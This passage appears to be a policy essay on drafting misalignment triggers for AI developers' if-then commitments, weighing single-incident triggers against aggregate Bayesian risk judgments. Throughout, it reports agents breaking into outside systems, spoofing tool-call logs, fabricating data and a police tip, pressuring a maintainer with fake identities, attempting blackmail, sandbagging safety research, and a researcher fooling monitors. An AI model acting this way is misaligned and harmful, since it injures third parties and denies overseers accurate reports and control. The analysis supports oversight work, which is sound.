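# Legibility versus sensitivity in triggers for AI misalignment commitments

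## What a misalignment trigger is and how it can be written

Companies that build advanced AI models have published promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Most of these are if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a stated protective action if a stated condition is met. The condition is called the trigger. The action might be to stop training the model, restrict who can use it, or withdraw it.

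Misalignment is one of the dangers such a promise can cover. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer by Carter Musheno published by the think tank CSIS, gives the mild example of a chatbot that advises walking to the car wash to avoid traffic, and the more serious one of a model that lies because lying serves some deeper goal. No developer would halt a training run over the mild example, but one that wants to promise a halt for serious cases has to decide beforehand what evidence will count. It can name a single event that outsiders can check, which is hard to dispute afterwards, or it can rely on its own overall judgment of many weaker signs, which may warn earlier but is much easier to dispute.

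### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In his version, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to implement them.

His worked example applies when a model can advise a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot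 do both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

The commitment appeals partly because people who disagree about how close the danger is can sign the same text. Those who think the capability is decades off expect it to require little more than some testing. Karnofsky also allows for a buffer. Because practical tests are easier than the real task, the developer can act when results suggest the model is nearing the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

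Three months later Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gave five criteria for a good condition, which he calls a tripwire:

- It connects to a plausible threat model, an account of how a model with this capability could harm society at large.
- Bringing the risk down could take difficult safeguards. Where a cheap fix exists, the developer can just apply it now.
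- Without those safeguards the damage could be very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The fourth criterion matters most for misalignment. Karnofsky observed that company policies of the time used phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance". This vagueness did little harm while models failed even the easy tests, since they were then far below the threshold on almost any reading, but it leaves a lot of room for interpretation once models pass them. A limit eval for the weapons case would have the model walk an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. If the model succeeds, no practical test could show that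 it lacks the weapons capability, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

He deliberately set aside enforcement, transparency and accountability. His criteria therefore help to decide whether a condition is testable, and leave open whether anyone but the developer could check the answer. (He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.)

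### Why misalignment is harder to write down

All six of Karnofsky's tripwires are capabilities, things a model is able to do. Companies also began with capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies, the earliest dating from September 2023. The thresholds usually covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind had a misalignment category, but it also consisted of capability levels. Anthropic had commitments on misalignment, but Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in a company risk report that these would apply only to future models past a capability threshold that none had yet reached. The European Union's Code of Practice, which METR quotes, requires developers to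 define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and lets them add propensities. Companies have since rewritten their policies, and Anthropic had reached version 3.2 of its policy by April 2026.

Misalignment is a propensity, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way. A model's ability to do harm is little evidence of that tendency. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure use harmful tools, reports that a model's general capability is largely decoupled from its safety propensity. The formal framework in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives each propensity an "ideal band", because both too much and too little can be faults. For example, a model too eager to follow instructions will carry out bad ones, while one too reluctant may resist correction. A threshold such as "act if the score passes 80" is therefore an awkward way to write a misalignment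 trigger, though it suits a capability trigger.

Misalignment may also be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. It warns that dangerous propensities could go undetected until a model is in use. It also says that it remains difficult to assess how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory safeguards are warranted.

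*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem mathematically. Let θ be a hypothesis about how the model behaves in every possible situation, and let P_θ be the probability distribution of results that a finite set of tests E would produce if θ were true. The tests can single out θ only if no other hypothesis θ′ has P_θ′ = P_θ. Now suppose the model's behaviour can depend on a signal Z that carries information about whether a test is going on, written I(Z; E) > 0. A model that behaves well everywhere and a model that behaves well only when Z points to a test can then produce exactly the same results, so passing the tests does not show which of the two a model is.

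Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply perfectly when its input openly signalled an evaluation and diverge when the same intent was only implied. This proves that such models can exist, but doesn't show how common they are. The theorem limits only what a clean result can establish. If a model breaks into something during a test, the testers have still seen it do so.

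A model's behaviour in a staged scenario, good or bad, may not carry over to real use, which limits what testers can conclude from it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, states that such tests are informative only if they are realistic. The institute's researchers collected records of its staff's everyday work with a coding agent to check whether models could tell tests from real use. Models often can, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats as a current problem that makes test results less trustworthy.

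Karnofsky's fourth criterion is hard to apply to misalignment. His cheap tests work because a model that cannot answer simple chemistry questions will presumably not guide anyone through a synthesis. But a model that behaves well when little is at stake may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to cause harm. A limit eval for misalignment would have to offer that opportunity without the model noticing that it is being tested, which would make the test nearly indistinguishable from deployment.

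In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), said that even for capabilities, tests able to rule one out were getting harder to make. He suggested that developers might have to base some future "ifs" on measures of use or on incident reports. For misalignment, these seem to be among the main options rather than a fallback.

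### Two forms of the clause

A pair of invented clauses shows the choice:

> If a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, we stop using it.

> If our overall assessment of misalignment risk rises above low, we stop training.

The first contains an incident trigger, meaning that a single event of a defined kind is enough to meet it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists many such events that have occurred, including one involving OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

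The second contains an aggregate trigger, which is met when an overall assessment of many pieces of evidence passes a stated level. Most of that evidence is weak signals, which are findings that raise the probability of misalignment without settling the question. The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the model is misaligned than if it is not. Suppose a misaligned model would tamper with a monitor in 20 percent of test runs and a well-aligned one, through clumsiness, in 5 percent. One observed case then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it multiplies the odds of misalignment by 4. Someone who had put the probability of misalignment at 1 percent would raise it to about 4 percent. That would justify investigating further but would hardly justify stopping training.

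The scale in the second clause is already in use, though the clause may look too loose to apply. Bowman and colleagues put the risk from misaligned autonomous actions at "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. Anthropic's risk report on its Mythos Preview model called overall risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. By the time The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A company with that rating would be one step away from triggering the invented clause.

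### What makes a trigger legible

Legibility is how easily someone outside the developer can tell, without specialist judgment, whether events have met the trigger. It has four parts, and a clause can do well on one and badly on another.

| Part of legibility | Unauthorised access to an outside system | Overall risk above "low" |
|---|---|---|
| The event can be observed | Usually leaves traces, if someone looks | No event, only a change of opinion inside the company |
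| An outsider can verify it | The owner of the system has its own records | Only with access to the developer's evidence |
| It can be attributed to the model | Requires ruling out a human instruction or a stolen account | Depends on the same question for each piece of evidence |
| Little interpretation is needed | Some, over "unauthorised" and "access" | A great deal, over "overall", "risk" and "low" |

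The incident clause does better than the risk-rating clause, but by less than one might expect, because it can be hard to establish what caused an incident. When an agent enters a system it should not have entered, the developer can say that a user told it to or that an engineer set the permissions wrongly, and the developer may own the logs that would settle the question. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's, could read those logs. They could also examine the evidence behind a risk rating, which would make the second clause easier to verify, though the meaning of "low" would be just as open to argument.

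A clause can fail because people interpret it differently, even when they agree on the facts. The LessWrong post *retroactive if then commitments* imagines a promise from 2020 to pause AI development if AI "exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". The post argues that models have already done this or come close, but concedes that this is debatable. Company texts have had a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and criticised the use of words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), thresholds in the field were still largely qualitative or capability-based in September 2026.

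### Sensitivity, and why it pulls the other way

A legible trigger is of little use if dangerous models don't meet it. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases in which the trigger is met before serious harm occurs. A trigger that only the catastrophe itself can meet therefore has a sensitivity of zero, however clear its wording. Lead time is the time between the trigger being met and the harm it is meant to prevent. A false alarm is a case in which the trigger is met although the model is not dangerous.

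None of these quantities covers what the developer does once a trigger is met. The response rate is the share of met triggers that are followed by the promised action, and it can change which trigger leads to action more often. If an aggregate trigger catches 80 percent of dangerous cases but the developer argues its way out of half of them, it acts in 40 percent. If an incident trigger catches only 50 percent but the developer honours it nine times in ten, it acts in 45 percent. This hypothetical example shows why someone would accept a less sensitive trigger.

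Legibility and sensitivity tend to conflict because the clearest events are narrow and often late, while early evidence is mostly faint, technical and internal to the company. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study based on 25 interviews, reports the same difficulty with red lines for automated AI research. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk, one interviewee said. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The sample was not random and the study was not about misalignment, but the reasoning still applies, because a misaligned model may go wrong in a way that a precise condition does not cover.

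This is a tendency, not a logical necessity. A badly drafted clause can be vague and also trigger too late, and redrafting it can improve both. Some early events are also concrete. The trigger "if a model disables a monitor during internal use" describes a specific event that could happen well before any outsider is harmed. Its legibility is poor mainly because nobody outside the company would see the event, and a developer could change that by giving an outsider access.

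## Triggers based on a single incident

People must do five things before the clause "if a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, we stop using it" obliges anyone to act. They must define the class of event in advance, detect an event, establish what happened, attribute it to the model and not to a user or a bug, and decide whether it matches the definition. The incidents of 2026 included problems at every step.

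### Defining the event

How often an incident trigger goes off depends mostly on how broadly its drafters define the event. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, counts any case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. It recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). In one case, a personal agent removed a stranger from a gym class waiting list to get its user a place. A trigger with that definition would have gone off about ten times a day across the industry that month.

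Drafters can narrow the definition by requiring that harm has occurred, but the developer may then be unable to tell whether the trigger has been met. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer may detect the theft, but the damage happens on somebody else's computers, where the developer cannot see it.

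Gomez and colleagues prefer the World Health Organization's approach, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately. They would use such pre-harm triggers when three conditions all hold: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm.

A drafter who wants a trigger between "any misbehaviour" and "proven harm" can look at METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which catalogues cases where agents acted clearly against the user's intention. It listed 44 when METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the same figure after the July breach.

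METR scores each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the bottom the agent stays within the task's bounds, and at the top it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. The number of incidents that would have met a trigger changes a great deal with the line:

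| Where the line is | Incidents in the catalogue past it |
|---|---|
| The agent acts clearly against the user's intention | 44 |
| It both overreaches and deceives | 25 |
| It takes steps that could fool the user even on closer review | 5 |
| It effectively disables monitors or erases evidence from logs | 0 |

The second line is too low for a promise to withdraw a model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to. Almost anyone would call crossing the last line serious, but no known incident had done so by June. The line with five incidents separates the cases best, but an assessor has to judge what would have fooled a user on closer review, which requires the specialist judgment that a legible trigger was supposed to avoid. METR uses a Claude Opus 4.7 model to place incidents within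 their tiers, and seven of the 44 incidents come from the system card (the company's published test report) for that model.

The catalogue is also a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where it picked the most interesting of over 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 come from public documents, and 21 of those are in Anthropic's system cards, probably in part because Anthropic describes its incidents in enough detail for METR to include them.

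### Detecting it and finding out what happened

An incident recorded in a log can't trigger a commitment until someone notices it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,000 evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour and reported three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent for the search, and that the search overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the fourth incident took place in January and that Anthropic identified the transcripts in August. If Anthropic had promised to stop using the model after such an incident, it would have unknowingly broken that promise for about seven months.

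Outsiders usually see even less. The Observatory hears of an incident only if a user notices it, recognises its significance and posts about it on X, so it says its figures are probably underestimates. Gomez and colleagues call the general problem "detection asymmetry". For most types of incident, the developer has almost all the early evidence and the least incentive to report it.

After an incident is detected, someone has to reconstruct it. METR wants an investigation to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed. It should also establish whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and what in their training led to the behaviour. An incident trigger requires only part of this, since a clause about unauthorised access can be met regardless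 of what the agent would have done in other circumstances. But even establishing what an agent did depends on records that the developer holds and that the agent may have altered.

The Hugging Face breach raised both problems. OpenAI gave Redwood Research, a safety research group that investigated alongside METR, about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, mostly from a single week in July. Redwood took no payment and praised the access as a precedent, but it did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. The investigators also found that agents had explored ways to manipulate or conceal records of their actions. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successfully spoofed tool calls, meaning faked records of the agent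 using a program. The investigators described the spoofing as small-scale, but it makes the zero in METR's June figures look less reliable, though METR might not count it as effective erasure of evidence.

No public body could have compelled a fuller inquiry. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. They added that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

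### Whose act it was, and whether it counts

The owner of a system can prove that somebody broke in without knowing who did it. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI before it knew that AI agents were behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). In another case, the research lab Transluce found rudimentary and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) says Transluce thought the pattern was consistent with OpenAI's agents but could not confidently link it to them. Neither organization could have invoked a developer's commitment using only its own evidence.

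Once investigators know which model acted, they still have to separate its conduct from other people's mistakes. OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had reached the internet because Irregular, an outside testing contractor, had misconfigured the test environment. An agent that mistakes the real internet for its test environment may attack a real company as part of the exercise. The conduct described by the UK's AI Security Institute is harder to excuse. The institute ran a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, as the Russian outlet The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей* reports. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The agents had not escaped, since the institute had allowed internet access as part of its standard procedure,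 but they did not have permission for what they did with that access.

The last step is to compare the established facts with the trigger's wording, and two small incidents show how poorly they can match. In July, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, the model submitted a form with a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The message went to spam and never reached investigators. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), the instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but did not expressly rule out submitting forms. The form was also open to the public, so the model probably gained no "unauthorised access", though most people would still say that a model should not send false evidence to the police.

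The second incident began with a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found an exposed API key (a password for software) in a public repository and used it without authorisation. When the key did not produce the figures, the model made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had requested. Using someone else's key is unauthorised access on any ordinary reading, so this incident would have obliged OpenAI to stop using the model, whereas the false murder tip would not have obliged Anthropic to do anything.

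A drafter could add "or submits false information to a public authority", but the next incident will probably need another addition. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site, as message boards to talk to one another, which was closer to spam than to hacking.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tried to find out systematically whether a set of written criteria would work on real cases. They were asking when an AI incident should lead to an international response, which is a different decision from withdrawing a model, but their assessor has to go through much the same steps. There are eight criteria, which the assessor takes in order:

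1. AI was a causal factor, with a stated level of confidence.
2. No exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
3. The incident involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control. Any of these leads to immediate escalation, whether or not harm has followed.
4. It shares a root cause with other recent incidents. If so, the assessor treats them as one.
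5. It has caused a recognised kind of harm, and the harm is severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 of 5).
6. Containing it takes international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a failure relevant to other systems or countries.

The assessor reaches one of three results: escalate, alert (share information or offer support) or discard. The paper applies the criteria to ten incidents, then varies the details to see when the result would change.

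| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored espionage using Claude Code; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the seeding of AI training data with pro-Kremlin disinformation |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
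| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; military target identification; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage case. The rules required each discard, so whether the discards count as misses depends on what the rules were meant to catch. The military case met an exclusion. In the school shooting, AI was a possible means of detection, not the cause of the attack. The ricin plot is more worrying for anyone drafting a trigger, because AI's involvement was unconfirmed and the assessor could not get past the first criterion. A trigger that requires confirmation of AI's role has the same weakness in the early days of a real emergency.

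Of the ten cases, the coding agent's is the closest to misalignment. Apparently on its own initiative, the agent researched and publicly targeted a maintainer who had rejected its proposed code. The case received only an alert. Nobody identified the operator or the underlying model, so no developer could have been held to a commitment over it.

Harms that build up from small events raised another difficulty. Grok users were producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, and OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single image or conversation would pass the severity threshold. According to the paper, the fourth criterion solved this by letting the assessor group the cases, which then passed the fifth. But the paper also reports that neither group reached level 4 in any one category on the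 quantified scale. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding those up. The two cases therefore seem to have passed because of the assessors' own judgment, which is a problem for criteria meant to replace it.

The test was small, and the people who designed the criteria also applied them. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Gomez and Machado's summary of the project, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommends walking through realistic incidents before adopting a definition and agreeing on measurable proxies for terms that nobody could apply under time pressure. A developer could do the same for its own clause with little effort. The police tip and the API key would make good first cases.

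### Why someone might still want one

An incident trigger makes the argument after the event much shorter, because a critic only has to show that one thing happened. To invoke an aggregate trigger, the critic has to win a debate about what dozens of ambiguous findings mean together. It also doesn't matter much whether the model recognised a test, since a break-in has happened whatever the model believed about its situation.

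The drafters can also leave motive out of the clause. Gomez and colleagues considered intent as a criterion but rejected it, partly because investigators can rarely determine it in the first hours. The WHO's rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Similarly, a developer could promise to stop using any model that breaks into an outside system and leave investigators to work out why it did so.

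Single events also get political attention. On 15 September, ten US House members from both parties wrote to their leaders to ask for swift legislation, citing the Hugging Face breach and similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. They called these incidents "warning shots". METR had published its 44 cases four months earlier, but the letter drew its main evidence from the review of the one attack. A board member who wants to halt a profitable model will probably find it easier to point to such an event than to a rating that has moved from "very low" to "low".

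The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), quoted earlier, split over whether "red lines" were a good idea, and even the supporters saw problems with them. The study defined red lines as limits that should lead to a big response from developers or governments when crossed. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to be interviewed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from the rest of industry or from nonprofits.

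A former frontier-company researcher made the remark about the dumb but trustworthy supervisor. It sums up the case for incident triggers well, because a crude rule is hard to talk one's way around. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit made the opposing point that a line tracks the risk less closely as it becomes more concrete. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or thought that any line would either come too early and block useful work or come too late to help.

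The interviews were about automated AI research, which develops gradually, so drawing a sharp line is especially hard. Breaking into a computer is a more definite event, so the drift may be smaller for triggers based on a single incident, although the police tip suggests that it does not disappear. Field and colleagues had Claude classify the transcripts for their charts of who held which view, and a single author developed the other categories, so the exact split of views deserves less weight than the reasons people gave.

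### The event may come late, or not at all

An incident happens only after a model has become willing and able to cause it, possibly long after. METR concluded in its May report that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. A developer whose trigger was an actual rogue deployment would not have had to act on that finding. METR also judged that the agents could not yet hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, but expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

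This argues for choosing an earlier event, such as the break-ins of 2026. They harmed some of the victims but fell far short of catastrophe, so a trigger tied to them would have left some lead time. The more serious problem is that a model good enough at concealment may never cause an incident that anyone detects. METR found that current agents are markedly weak at stealth and at anticipating an adversary. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had also monitored the notes and brainstorming, which a model currently has to produce in readable text. That protection depends on models continuing to reason in readable text.

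A year without incidents is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would be careful. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-aligned model has a 5 percent chance of causing a visible incident in a year, through clumsiness or bad luck, and a misaligned but careless one has a 60 percent chance. A clean year then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and cuts the odds that the model is misaligned by more than half. If the misaligned model is careful and has only a 10 percent chance of being seen, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and the clean year barely changes the odds. METR's own catalogue has this limitation, since it would not include an agent that had successfully erased its traces, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

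### Explaining the event away

Even a visible and well-documented event may not persuade the people who have to act on it. The Hugging Face breach had competing explanations within weeks. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* called it a systems problem more than an alignment problem. The Foundation for American Innovation called it a "normal accident", a term for failures that complex systems produce in ordinary operation. Critics of the industry have blamed lax security for many of the year's incidents, while OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on tasks so hard that agents turned to cheating. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* called the breach a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways.

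These accounts are more compatible than they sound, because a security lapse explains how an agent was able to get out and the alignment account explains why it did. If misalignment includes using means that the developer did not intend, the escape counts as misalignment however poor the security was. The lapse still matters to what the developer should do next, since fixing a sandbox takes much less work than retraining a model.

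The Mythos 5 case in the UK institute's tests is harder to attribute to a bug. The agent wrote malicious code and created false online identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving it. According to Associated Press, Anthropic's review found that the model was very hard to divert from its attack, even when the company told it that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic added that its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

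Another explanation is that the model was imitating text it was trained on. In tests from 2025, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario, which the researchers had built to leave it few alternatives. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train this behaviour out. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports the company's view that the behaviour came mainly from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. That may well be right, but it is a poor reason to discount the behaviour, because the model still attempted blackmail, whatever the cause. If anything, the explanation suggests that the tendency could appear in any model trained on the same text. Anthropic treated the behaviour as misalignment and changed its training.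 Several later models scored zero on the original test, though the company cautioned that the models might have been exposed to information about the test beforehand.

The best defence against all these explanations is probably to write the clause about conduct alone, and let the developer use the explanation later to argue for lifting the restriction. But on a strict reading of such a clause, the UK institute's tests would have stopped both companies' models, including OpenAI's for two cases of going online in ways its instructions prohibited. A developer would then be tempted to call the clause disproportionate and ignore it, and developers would respond less often to serious cases too.

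### Looking less hard

A developer bound by an incident trigger faces consequences for every incident it finds. It can limit these by behaving better, but also by searching fewer transcripts, classifying events as bugs, or leaving them unnamed. OpenAI told ITPro that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The framework it published in September prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, and leaves more objective criteria for later. Rules like these let the company decide which events the public hears about, and the House members complained in their letter about "self-selected public reporting".

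There is no direct evidence that any developer has searched less to avoid triggering a commitment. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic widened their searches after the first incident and published unflattering results. But neither would have automatically lost a model because of what it found, so their candour is weak evidence of how a company would behave under a binding trigger. Giving outsiders access to the transcripts would reduce the temptation to search less. Anthropic came across its fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

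## Triggers based on an overall judgment of the evidence

Under the clause "if our overall assessment of misalignment risk rises above low, we stop training," a developer has to weigh everything it knows about a model, from test results to staff complaints. Findings that would each justify only a closer look can together justify stopping, even without a specific incident and possibly long before the model harms anyone. But someone has to decide how much weight to give each finding and how much the findings overlap, and those decisions can determine whether training stops.

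### The arithmetic of weak signals

Bayes' rule gives the standard method. The assessor starts with the odds of misalignment before seeing the evidence, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio (LR) of each signal:

> final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

This works only if the signals are independent, meaning that an assessor who already knew whether the model was misaligned would learn nothing about one signal from seeing another.

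Suppose an assessor puts the probability of misalignment at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Five signals then turn up, each twice as probable if the model is misaligned as if it is not. If the signals are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, giving odds of 32 to 9, or a probability of 78 percent. If all five repeat one fact, for example because five monitoring tools flagged the same transcript, the assessor should multiply the odds by 2 only once, which gives a probability of 18 percent.

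The answer also changes with the strength of each signal:

| What the five signals amount to | Each ratio is 1.5 | Each ratio is 2 | Each ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent facts | 46% | 78% | 96% |
| Three independent facts | 27% | 47% | 75% |
| One fact, repeated | 14% | 18% | 25% |

Suppose the clause requires the developer to stop at 50 percent. With five independent facts, it must stop if each ratio is 2 but may continue if each is 1.5. Nobody can measure these ratios that precisely. To estimate one, researchers need misaligned models for comparison, and they mostly have models they deliberately made misaligned, which may behave differently from one that became misaligned by accident. A developer that wants to continue can therefore choose 1.5 without saying anything provably false. It can also accept the ratio of 2 and argue that the five signals amount to only three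 independent facts, which lowers the probability from 78 percent to 47 percent.

The starting probability is just as open to argument. An assessor who started at 1 percent would reach 24 percent after the same five independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.

Reassuring evidence works the same way in reverse. For example, a model might pass five tests, each of which a misaligned model is half as likely to pass as an aligned one. These results lower the probability of misalignment from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent if the tests are independent, but only to about 5 percent if a shared flaw means they count as a single test. Treating the flawed tests as independent would therefore understate the probability of misalignment by a factor of about fifteen.

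### A pattern that no single case would show

Some misbehaviour is visible only when many actions are considered together. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on safety research without telling the researchers. Staff first noticed the problem on 20 August, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Astra kept adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days, then moved quickly with a different model.

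OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

A single case can provide very little evidence. Suppose that a model that is holding back leaves 90 percent of items unfinished and one working normally leaves 84 percent. One unfinished item then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.84, or about 1.07, in favour of holding back, which is almost no evidence. If the model finishes 10 items out of 100, the combined ratio is about 4.5. If it finishes 50 out of 500, the ratio is about 1,900. (Items within one task are not fully independent, so the real ratios would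 be lower.) An incident trigger would have had little to detect, because each unfinished item looks like an ordinary failure. OpenAI's own monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of the sessions that staff had complained about.

The measurement shows that Astra was holding back, but not why. OpenAI's simplest explanation is excessive caution. The gap was still 5 percentage points after its researchers removed the cases in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 after they removed those in which Astra explicitly decided in its private reasoning to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 after they removed every case with even a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning. Telling the model to be careful widened the original gap by half. IT之家 adds that OpenAI found no sign in the reasoning that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety work, but could not rule out motives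 that the model had not written down.

The reactions that the blogger thezvi collected in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* show how much informed readers can disagree about the weight of one finding. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was merely uncomfortable with jobs like training other models to break rules. The researcher Neel Nanda answered that an aligned model would have said so. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the industry, took the result as a sign that developers do not understand their models and should back off. None of the three disputed the six-point gap. As evidence of dangerous misalignment, roon would give it a likelihood ratio not far above 1, and Soares would give it a much higher one.

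### Evidence that overlaps

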